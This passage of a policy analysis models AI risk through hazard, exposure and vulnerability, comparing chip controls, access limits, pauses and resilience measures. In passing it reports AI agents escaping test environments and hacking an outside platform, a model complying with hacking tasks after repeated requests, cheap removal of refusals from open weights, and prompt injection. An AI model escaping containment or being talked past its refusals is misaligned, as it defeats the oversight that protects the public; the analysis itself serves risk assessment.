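Multiplying averages can put priorities in the wrong order. Suppose that every year shops suffer 1,000 attacks, one in five reaches an open system, and the average loss from those is £6 million. Shops then lose £1.2 billion a year. An official using this method would rank shops above hospitals, although hospitals lose more.

It also leads officials to undervalue emergency services. A repair team that halved hospitals' losses per attack in bad years, and did nothing in quiet ones, would reduce the average loss from £5 million to £3 million. The formula gives a saving of £400 million a year, but the actual saving would be £600 million.

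Correlation can also make the formula overestimate the cost. If hospitals were so alert during waves of attacks that the average loss was £2 million in bad years and £8 million in quiet ones, the true cost would be only £700 million.

Analysts can correct for correlation between the parts of the formula if they have enough data. The National Research Council notes that they could in principle estimate each part conditional on the others and still multiply the estimates. It considers feedback harder to deal with, because a decision about one part changes the others.

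### Restrictions that also disarm defenders

Dual use is a common source of feedback in AI policy. Suppose a government restricts a model that finds flaws in software, and the number of attacks falls by 40%. Defenders had been using the same model to find and repair flaws, so without it the average loss per attack rises by 50%. The risk is now 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 of what it was, a reduction of 10%, although an analyst who looked only at the hazard would report 40%.

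A restriction that lowers the hazard by a fraction h but raises vulnerability by a fraction v reduces overall risk only if v is less than h / (1 − h). If a restriction cuts the hazard by 40%, it increases risk when vulnerability rises by more than about 67%. If the government let trusted defenders keep the model and vulnerability rose by only 10%, risk would fall by 34%. How much a restriction reduces risk can therefore depend as much on who is exempt as on how many attacks it prevents.

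Making a tool freely available can backfire in the same way. If it helped defenders reduce the average loss per attack by 30% but led to 50% more attacks, the risk would rise by 5%.

Labeling a capability a hazard can lead analysts to overlook its benefits. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six kinds of catastrophe, and treats dangerous model capabilities as hazards because they are dual-use. The label is reasonable for tracing how harm occurs. But an official who counts restricting a biology model as pure gain will miss the medical research the model could have supported, some of which might have made the population less vulnerable to biological weapons.

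Protective measures can cause feedback too, by increasing exposure. Dykes can encourage people to settle behind them, and a hospital that trusts its new defences might connect more equipment to the internet.

### Damage beyond repair

Losses sometimes suddenly become much worse, which the formula also misses, because multiplication implies that they grow in proportion to the number of successful attacks. An ice storm in eastern Canada in 1998 did only moderate direct economic damage, according to the National Research Council. But it disrupted or shut down transport, electricity and water services for weeks, and the indirect effects were catastrophic.

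Suppose a country's repair teams can handle up to 60 successful attacks a year, at a cost of £5 million each. If there are more, the backlog grows until essential services collapse, which costs £10 billion. The country currently suffers 200. Halving either the number of attempted attacks or the exposure would leave 100 successful ones, which is still too many. Doing both would leave 50, and the cost would fall to £250 million. The two measures are now complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. An agency that assessed them one at a time would reject both, although together they would save £9.75 billion.

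Agencies rarely know exactly where such a threshold lies. Without that knowledge, either measure alone would make a collapse less likely, but there would still be a case for assessing them together. For long-term infrastructure investment, the National Research Council preferred modeling how failures spread through a network rather than scoring individual sites, partly because such models can show what happens when several sites fail at once.

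For permanent catastrophes, whether measures are substitutes depends partly on the unit of measurement. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that if the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe is constant, making it ten times smaller makes the average wait ten times longer. At a 1% yearly chance, the average wait is 100 years. Halving one part of the risk adds 100 years, and then halving another adds 200 more. The second measure therefore does less than the first to reduce expected yearly losses but adds more years of survival. The chance may not stay constant for centuries, but the calculation helps explain why people who worry mainly about extinction may want both strict restrictions and strong defences.

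Other industries use more than cost comparisons to guard against their worst outcomes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. For AI, such guarantees would require systems that engineers can verify are safe, which the paper describes as an urgent research need.

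### Following a scenario from cause to harm

Several groups now model AI risk by tracing particular events step by step instead of estimating three totals. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start by choosing scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep only those that are plausible and representative. For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, how often each attacker tries, the chance of success at every step, and the damage from a successful attack. They first make these estimates for a world without AI models, then ask experts how much a model of a given ability would change each one. A computer simulation combines the estimates into a range of possible losses.

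An invented example shows how this differs from the three-part formula. Fifty gangs each attempt 20 attacks a year. Each attack has a 50% chance of breaking in, then an 80% chance of avoiding detection, then a 50% chance of doing damage. About 200 attacks a year succeed, and at £5 million each they cost £1 billion. Now suppose an AI model lets each gang attempt 40 attacks a year and raises the chance of breaking in to 60%. Successful attacks rise to about 480 a year and cost £2.4 billion.

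Comparing losses with and without the AI model shows the most that restricting it could save. Removing the model completely would save only £1.4 billion, because the gangs would still attack without it. Halving the damage per attack would save almost as much, £1.2 billion, because better recovery helps against every attack, with or without AI. Officials who hear that a restriction would "halve the hazard" should ask whether it would halve all attacks or only the additional ones that AI makes possible.

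The steps also show which capabilities matter most. If AI raises the chance of success at a difficult step from 1% to 10%, the risk becomes ten times larger. If it raises the chance at an easy step from 80% to 100%, the risk grows by only a quarter. Murray and colleagues therefore suggest that safeguards could focus on a capability that opens up a whole path to harm.

Scenario models still rely on multiplication, so they can have the same faults as the formula. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method, partly addresses correlation by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. But most current models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption that Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call "rarely justified" in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Correcting it is laborious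 because a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated.

Feedback is also still hard to model. Murray and colleagues avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path, which keeps the model manageable but omits much of what happens when attackers switch paths. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives an example of attackers learning, in which a criminal uses 100 failed phishing messages to design the next one. A model that treats every attempt alike would underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

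Jackson and colleagues compare the scenario method with Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of one event depends on others. The networks can include defenders' tools alongside attackers' capabilities, so they are better suited to dual use. But a standard network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. The researchers, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on which kind of model suits which AI risk.

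Less precise methods avoid some of these demands. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because precise probabilities would need historical data that often do not exist. This is sensible for deciding whether a danger is serious, but less useful for choosing between measures, since restrictions that cut the risk by 10% and by 40% might well leave it in the same band.

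### Comparing measures by cost

An agency without a detailed model can still use the three parts as a checklist. An official who goes through them will notice, for example, that a plan to restrict a hacking tool does nothing about hospitals' old software. To choose between measures, the official should record how each affects all three parts, including unwanted effects and attackers' likely reactions, then divide the proportional reduction in expected losses by the measure's cost. After buying the best measure, the official should recalculate the value of the rest. The table shows the reduction per pound for four invented measures, measured against the original risk of £1 billion.

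| Measure | Yearly cost | Effect on the parts | Yearly saving | Saving per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a hacking tool from everyone | £20 million | Hazard −40%, vulnerability +50% | £100 million | £5.00 |
| Withdraw it from everyone except trusted defenders | £30 million | Hazard −35%, vulnerability +10% | £285 million | £9.50 |
| Disconnect some systems from the internet | £40 million | Exposure −20% | £200 million | £5.00 |
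| Improve backups | £25 million | Vulnerability −30% | £300 million | £12.00 |

The agency would buy backups first, which would reduce the risk to £700 million. The restriction with exemptions would then save about £200 million, or £6.65 per pound spent, while disconnecting systems would save £140 million, or £3.50 per pound spent. With a budget of £55 million, the agency would buy the backups and the restriction with exemptions.

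The cost of a restriction has to include what legitimate users lose. If withdrawing the tool also prevented £200 million worth of useful work, the restriction with exemptions would cost £230 million. That is less than the £285 million it saves on its own, but more than it saves once the backups are in place. Where there may be a threshold, the agency should compare whole packages, because this procedure can reject measures that work only in combination.

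The reduction must also be measured in expected losses rather than a score. The National Research Council was shown an index of security for part of Chicago that rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after some hypothetical improvements, which officials described as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The Council could not tell whether this meant 31% fewer deaths, 31% lower costs or neither. It also pointed out that a 20% error in each figure could reverse their order. With errors of that size in the table, the agency could not be confident that backups were better value than the restriction with exemptions, but it could still rank both above the other two measures.

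## Can the three parts of AI risk be measured?

An agency that compares policy measures by cost needs figures for hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Developers and outside evaluators publish many figures on what AI models can do. Statistics on who uses AI are also common, but they contain little information about who depends on it. Methods for measuring how badly an attack or failure would hurt people are mostly still prototypes.

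### Tests of dangerous capabilities

By December 2025, twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, had published safety policies for their frontier models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. These policies rely on capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone develop a biological weapon, mount a cyberattack or automate AI research, and developers commit to testing whether a model is getting close to one.

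The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model, and the testers compare the success rates. Suppose 2 of 20 people succeed without the model and 5 of 20 with it. The model seems to make success 2.5 times as likely, the kind of number required for scenario models. But chance could easily produce a gap of that size in such small groups, and the test doesn't measure how many people would attempt a real attack.

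Capability tests are most reassuring when models fail them, because a model that cannot do the easier tasks an attack requires probably cannot do the whole attack. Once a model passes nearly everything, the test no longer shows how much more it could do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes this happening early that year to METR's "time horizon" tests, which measure the length of tasks models can complete. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

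Combining many tests into one score, as Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* does, helps analysts follow the trend but does not give the score a fixed meaning. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the degree Celsius, which always represents the same amount of extra heat. A model that gains ten points on an index may have become slightly more dangerous or much more so. Officials therefore cannot substitute a capability score for a number of attacks in the risk formula.

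### Computing power as a legal proxy

Lawmakers have mostly based legal thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model, which developers can estimate before they start, rather than on test scores. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. SB 53, a 2025 California law, sets a threshold ten times higher. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page says the law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning.

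The California definition no longer identifies which models are at the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the LessWrong forum. As a reply there points out, the largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

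A company that has trained even one model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" under state law, so its company-wide duties remain. But duties tied to a particular frontier model, such as publishing a report on it before release, do not apply to the company's models below that threshold. Those models may still exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 operations.

Fixed compute thresholds become less informative as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous ability requires 2 × 10^26 operations this year, and developers need only a third as many each following year. After one year, a company could train a model with the same ability using less compute than California's threshold, and after three years, less than the EU's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned of this problem soon after SB 53 passed. It also noted that DeepSeek's models fell below California's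 threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

*California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change its definitions.

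Kaplan discusses an alternative measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. It reflects better methods as well as more computation. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers train models to solve problems and write code, so two models with the same loss can have different abilities.

### Counting incidents

The hazard also depends on how often AI systems do something harmful, and records of this are patchy. In November 2026 the Governor of California referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Officials who rely on mandatory reports can miss such incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI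 models, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Most of the evidence also comes from the companies whose products it concerns. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that the law relies on frontier companies to disclose their evidence, while government bodies check their claims. This is a reasonable start, because the companies have much of the expertise. But a rise in reported incidents could mean that models are behaving worse or that companies are reporting more.

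### Who and what AI can reach

The easiest way to measure exposure is to count users. One of the AI Act's criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk is its impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Statistical offices also survey firms about their use of AI. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, about 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier.

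These figures describe exposure fairly well when the users are also the people at risk, as with a companion chatbot. They omit anyone affected by someone else's use of AI, such as a job applicant rejected by a model or the target of an attack. A hospital that has never bought an AI product is still exposed to criminals who use AI to break into its computers. The relevant figure for that hospital is how many of its systems an outsider can reach.

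Counts of users also do not show which AI models those users depend on, or how heavily. Suppose ten hospitals buy scheduling software from ten different suppliers, all of which rely on the same AI model. A survey would record ten hospitals using ten products, but a failure of the model could disrupt every hospital on the same morning. Some of the managers might not know that they were using the model. Another hospital might use AI far more often, but only to draft letters that its staff could easily write themselves.

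Finance has a partial way to measure exposure. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, including which contracts support critical functions. Supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers on which too much of the financial system depends. A similar register for hospitals or electricity companies could record which AI model each product uses and how long the organisation could manage without it. The second item concerns vulnerability rather than exposure, but the same manager could probably provide both.

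### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

Gandhi and colleagues' framework is the most direct attempt to measure vulnerability to AI. Its headings are similar to those used in disaster research. Vulnerability covers background conditions such as poor population health, coping capacity covers resources such as emergency services, and adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures such as public policies, including "transformative" changes that permanently reshape a society's systems. The researchers tried the framework on Australia, with cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks as examples.

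An assessor has to choose indicators for each heading. The table gives an invented set for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals in two countries.

| Heading | Indicator | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Hospital computers with software that no longer receives security updates | 30% | 10% |
| Coping capacity | Hospitals that restored patient records within 24 hours in the last drill | 80% | 40% |
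| Adaptive capacity | Hospitals with a funded plan to replace old software | 20% | 60% |

Country A recovers quickly but is doing little about its old software, so it should probably pay to replace it. Country B needs better backups and more drills. None of the indicators is about AI, and a health ministry could collect all of them without knowing which model criminals will use next year.

The categories overlap because adaptive capacity includes measures that make shocks less likely, which can reduce the hazard. A country that banned a hacking tool might therefore seem to have become more adaptable, even though its hospitals were no better prepared for an attack.

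In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) use the framework to measure how companies' decisions affect society, whereas Gandhi and colleagues had measured society as the setting in which companies make decisions about AI. Simons and colleagues focus on companies that deploy AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks, whether or not those companies train the underlying models.

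A company that deploys agents increases vulnerability by making more people and institutions depend on them. It can increase coping capacity by giving customers monitoring tools and help during an incident. It might build adaptive capacity by banning the use of its agents in critical settings, publishing what it has learned from failures, or advising customers to keep a person involved. A tool that gave defenders a lasting advantage over attackers would count as transformative.

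Simons and colleagues consider threats such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and an agent obeys them. An assessor might check whether the company lets customers limit what an agent can do and provides a log for tracing what went wrong. Simons and colleagues also warn that agents can interact in ways that testing each agent alone would not reveal, so measuring deployment helps fill a gap in capability testing.

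The indicators were tried on Microsoft's public documents. These are easy to examine and allow comparisons between companies, but they show what a company offers rather than what its customers do. If a company offers excellent monitoring but only 5% of customers switch it on, an assessment of its documents will overestimate how much the monitoring reduces risk.

### The ratings of 272 experts

Where data are missing, researchers can ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a Delphi survey, in which participants give anonymous ratings, see the spread of answers and each other's reasons, and can then revise their ratings. Experts from 37 countries took part in three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. They also rated how vulnerable seven types of actor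 and 14 economic sectors were, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how responsible each type of actor was for addressing each risk.

AI users and affected members of the public received median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. AI developers typically received 3 or 4, and companies that supply computing power and data mostly received 2. Responsibility ratings showed the opposite pattern, with the affected public receiving 2 or 3 for most risks and developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities receiving 4 or 5. Information, finance and national security were rated the most vulnerable sectors, while hotels, restaurants and farming were among the least vulnerable.

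The study counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. With 50 experts, this requires at least 45 answers within one point and at least 31 on the median. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the pairs of actor and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable" (5), but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" (3). The rule may explain some of this difference. The median can be 5 only if at least half the experts answered 5, which almost meets the 60% requirement, but it can be 3 even when few experts answered 3, if the rest split between 2 and 4.

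The ratings are also hard to fit into the three-part formula because the study defined vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity together. A bank might score 4 because it uses AI throughout its business or because one failure would ruin it, and those problems need different remedies. A rating of 4 doesn't mean twice the expected loss of a rating of 2, and a rating for all of healthcare doesn't show which hospitals need money.

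The experts also did not assess particular safeguards. They put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, by 2030 at 21.5% if governments and companies carried on as before, and at 12% if they took "pragmatic" measures. But the survey did not define those measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones, and nobody can tell how much of the estimated reduction in risk came from lowering the hazard and how much from lowering vulnerability.

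The study acknowledges that its participants may have been unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. It also distinguishes disputes about who is vulnerable, most of which better evidence could settle, from disputes about responsibility, which more data may not resolve because they are largely about values.

### What a mature disaster index can do

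Disaster researchers have been working on these problems for longer. The INFORM Risk Index, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre develops with humanitarian organisations, ranks 191 countries by their risk of humanitarian crises. It combines several dozen indicators into three scores from 0 to 10, with hazard and exposure sharing one score. Vulnerability covers conditions such as poverty, inequality and the number of displaced people. Lack of coping capacity covers weak government, poor infrastructure and limited access to healthcare. The index then multiplies the three and takes the cube root:

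Risk = (Hazard and exposure × Vulnerability × Lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

The cube root keeps the result between 0 and 10. A country with scores of 8, 4 and 2 has a product of 64 and a risk score of 4. If it halves its vulnerability score from 4 to 2, the product falls to 32 and the risk score falls by only 21%, to about 3.2. In the formula for expected losses, halving vulnerability would halve the risk. INFORM can therefore help a donor decide which countries to examine first, but its scores do not show how many lives or how much money a programme would save.

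INFORM can combine hazard with exposure because analysts can lay a map of floods or earthquakes over a map of where people live. AI risk has no equivalent map, because an attacker can reach a computer on another continent as easily as one nearby, and a company's exposure can change as soon as it switches suppliers.

Composite scores also depend on their weights. Suppose an analyst converts the hospital indicators above into scores out of 100, with higher scores meaning better preparedness. Country A gets 70, 80 and 20, and Country B gets 90, 40 and 60. With equal weights, B scores higher, by 63 to 57. If the analyst doubles the weight of coping capacity, the second score, A scores higher, by 62.5 to 57.5.

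In 2020 Seth Spielman and colleagues examined the Social Vulnerability Index, a widely used American measure, and found that different ways of calculating it from the same data could give the same place very different scores. Some changes that should make a place more vulnerable lowered its score. Another common criticism is that poverty, weak government and poor infrastructure tend to occur together, so an index that includes all three may largely be measuring national income several times.

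That would be a particular problem for AI, because rich countries usually do well on general measures of vulnerability but have more hospitals, banks and power stations that rely on software. An agency that borrowed INFORM's vulnerability scores might conclude that Denmark was at little risk from AI. Researchers can compare a flood index with losses from past floods, but there are too few well-recorded AI disasters to test an AI index in this way. Publishing the separate indicators would therefore be safer than publishing a ranking.

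### Does measurement pull policy towards the hazard?

Hazard is the best measured of the three, but mainly in terms of what particular models can do. Nobody has comparably good figures for how often people or AI systems will use those capabilities to do harm. For exposure, it is easy to count users but hard to measure dependence on AI. For vulnerability, there is a promising framework, a set of expert ratings and many relevant statistics that other agencies collect for their own purposes.

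There is some direct evidence that ease of measurement shapes the law. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A definition based on computing power does well on all three criteria, while one based on how many hospitals depend on a model would do badly, even if it were a better guide to the harm. Simons and colleagues suggest that AI governance concentrates on frontier companies partly because computing power is easy to detect and quantify, while deployment is spread among many firms.

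But measurement is unlikely to be the only reason. A few companies train the most capable models, and the experts in the Delphi study held those companies mainly responsible for the risks. A government might sensibly regulate them first even if it had perfect data on hospitals. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that American bills often set a high computing threshold, which also has the advantage of sparing small firms.

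Officials may leave out whatever they cannot measure, as FEMA did with vulnerability in its security grants. An AI agency would make the same mistake if it ranked risks by model capability alone. It could partly avoid this by spending some of its measurement budget on hospital drills and supplier registers. The data from these would also stay useful longer than the results of many capability tests, because old software remains a weakness whichever model attackers use.

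## How far, and for how long, can restricting capabilities reduce the hazard?

A few companies train the most capable AI models, so a government that wants to reduce the hazard can start with them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that affect which capabilities developers build from measures that affect who can use them. Nearly all these measures also prevent some useful work, and most become less effective as more developers catch up.

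### The instruments, from training to use

The most thorough restriction is not to build a capability at all. If nobody trains a model that can help design a pathogen, nobody can steal it or bypass its safeguards. But vaccine researchers lose its help too, and a developer can rarely leave out just one skill. For example, a model that repairs software flaws has to be able to find them. Holding back also achieves little if a rival goes ahead, although rivals are less certain to do so than people often assume. *The history, epistemology and strategy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes varied cases of delay and restraint, even for technologies that once seemed almost inevitable. It argues that people probably underestimate how often this happens, because technologies that nobody deployed are hard to study.

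Developers can also filter the training data, for example by removing the virology papers most useful for making a weapon. Unlearning tries to remove such knowledge after training. A model that lacks the knowledge cannot pass it on, however cleverly someone phrases the request, and Bernardi and colleagues count unlearning among the safeguards that are harder to undo. Removing the knowledge also makes the model less useful to students and to scientists fighting diseases. Filtering fails if users supply the missing papers themselves, or if the model can work out the answer from what it did learn. It probably works better for specialised facts than for hacking, which relies on many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

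Once a model exists, its developer can limit who uses it. Many developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model. This deprives customers of several advantages of open weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on it not to change. Access limits fail when someone steals or leaks the weights, or when another developer publishes a similar model. Meta's Llama model leaked online in 2023, a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request.

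Built-in refusals leave a model available but stop it from helping with certain requests. Developers train the model to decline these requests and add filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. This preserves most legitimate work, though the model may also refuse to help a security tester check a hospital's defences. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Determined users look for ways around refusals, and people who have the weights can often remove them cheaply. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

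Export controls on chips limit how large a model developers in the target country can train and how many copies they can run. Governments have some leverage because the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, and large data centres are hard to hide (Carlsmith, 2026, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*). But a shortage of chips also holds back the target country's hospitals and universities, and buyers may get round the controls by smuggling chips or renting computers elsewhere. Export controls on models can stop foreigners from using a model that its developer hosts, but they cannot recall weights that are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still work at the right chokepoints.

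In a pause, developers stop training more capable models for a time, but existing models stay in use. A pause delays both known and unforeseen dangerous capabilities, but it also delays new medicines and other benefits. It fails if developers carry on in secret, or if a large country refuses to join or later pulls out.

### The case for acting at the source

A successful restriction protects everyone at once. Suppose 5,000 hospitals would each have to spend £200,000 to defend themselves against a new hacking tool, a total of £1 billion. If only one company has the tool, that company could probably keep it from criminals for much less. Hospitals without money or technical staff would then be as safe from the tool as the rest.

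Some victims can do almost nothing to protect themselves. For example, Bernardi and colleagues report that people have used open-weight models to make fake intimate images of others without their consent. The victims could not have prevented this by being better prepared.

Restriction may also be the only measure that works if the harm would be permanent. A country can rebuild its hospitals' computers after an attack, but Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that people might be unable to cope after losing control of a powerful AI system. Governments cannot safely wait for proof in such cases. However, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society vulnerable.

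Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that researchers need time to learn how to make each generation of AI safe before developers build the next one. If they did not have enough time and the result would be extinction, a government that had ruled out slowing down would in effect be planning for everyone to die. Carlsmith therefore wants governments to have the option of slowing development if stronger evidence shows that they need to.

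Carlsmith uses an example to answer the common objection that no country will slow down while its rivals race ahead. Suppose a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the country has good reason to race too, because winning would lower the chance of extinction from 60% to 50% and it would rather win anyway. But if the rival is going slowly, racing would raise the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%, and winning may well not be worth that extra risk.

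Each country in the example therefore has reason to go slowly as long as it trusts the other to do the same. This is more hopeful than an ordinary arms race, in which each side gains by building weapons whatever the other does. But both governments must still believe in the danger, and Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that didn't believe in it might race anyway.

### What a pause would cost

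Even a perfectly enforced pause would have a downside. While it lasted, people would keep dying from causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent, and civilisation would still face other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends civilisation's prospects at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the two combined.

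Suppose each of the first three years of a pause lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and each later year lowers it by 0.3 points. The first three years are worthwhile by either standard. A fourth is worthwhile for humanity's long-term survival, where the threshold is 0.1 points, but not for the survival of people alive today, where it is 0.75. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations and expects that a wise, well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years. But the same reasoning counts against requiring a formal proof of safety before a pause can end, because the last improvements in safety might not justify the extra delay.

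A real pause would create further problems. If an international body had to approve each new model, its staff would need to see how the model worked, and American officials would expect any Chinese inspectors to pass the secrets home. Countries could avoid this by merging their projects, or one country could use military dominance to impose the rules on the others. Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that arrangements like these would concentrate power dangerously. A pause might also give authoritarian countries time to catch up with democratic ones.

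Carlsmith is more optimistic about rules within one country. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve models without controlling them. Carlsmith thinks international limits on computing power could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but is much less confident about decades. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite having joined a treaty against them, and research on better training methods would be hard to detect too.

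### How quickly others catch up

Training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), who trace the trend to better training methods and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3 by 2024.

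If the cost of training falls by a factor of g every year, a developer with a fixed budget B can afford a capability that costs C today after t years:

t = ln(C / B) / ln(g)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better methods alone make training about six times as efficient each year. Suppose a capability costs £100 million to train today and a small company has £1 million. At that rate, the cost would fall to about £17 million after one year, £2.8 million after two and £460,000 after three. The company could afford it after about 31 months.

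Because the formula uses a logarithm, even severe limits on computing power would cause only modest delays. Halving the company's computing budget would add less than five months, and cutting it by 90% would add about 15. Slowing research would cause a longer delay. Carlsmith uses an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), in which the computation needed halves every eight months. At that rate, the company would have to wait 53 months instead of 31.

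The table applies both rates to a project that continues in secret while the leading developers pause.

| Secret project's computing power, as a share of the leader's | Time to catch up if needs halve every 8 months | Time to catch up if efficiency rises sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10% | 27 months | 15 months |
| 1% | 53 months | 31 months |

At the faster rate, a pause of several years would work only if inspectors could keep secret projects to a very small share of the leader's computing power, or if the pause itself slowed research. A pause might slow research by leaving fewer chips for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. The table is also based on the assumption that the secret project has the best methods, so a leader that protected its methods from spies would gain time.

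Carlsmith suggests that governments could tighten the limits on computing power as methods improve. But in five years, a limit low enough to stop a dangerous model might also cover thousands of harmless projects. Bernardi and colleagues warn that rules tied to a fixed level of capability could eventually apply to individual citizens, which would be impractical and undesirable.

Many criminals will never need to train a model, because they can download one. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, as of October 2026 the best open-weight model matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. On Epoch AI's general capabilities index, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with about three months in a similar study in October 2025. Those figures do not suggest that open-weight models are steadily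 closing the gap.

In hacking, however, AISI found that open-weight models' lag behind closed models had shrunk to 4 to 7 months, from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the 32-step attack, it got about as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often a real attack would succeed.

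*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compared results on public and private tests, concluded that open models may lag closed ones by almost twice as long as public tests suggest. But open models can be much cheaper to run. A long attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with either of two closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

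Developers can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. This gives their model some of the stronger model's abilities without their having to repeat all the research. OpenAI and other US developers have publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, though it is unclear how much this has shortened the lag. US developers can ban customers they suspect of distillation, but any company that sells its model's answers widely gives competitors material to train on.

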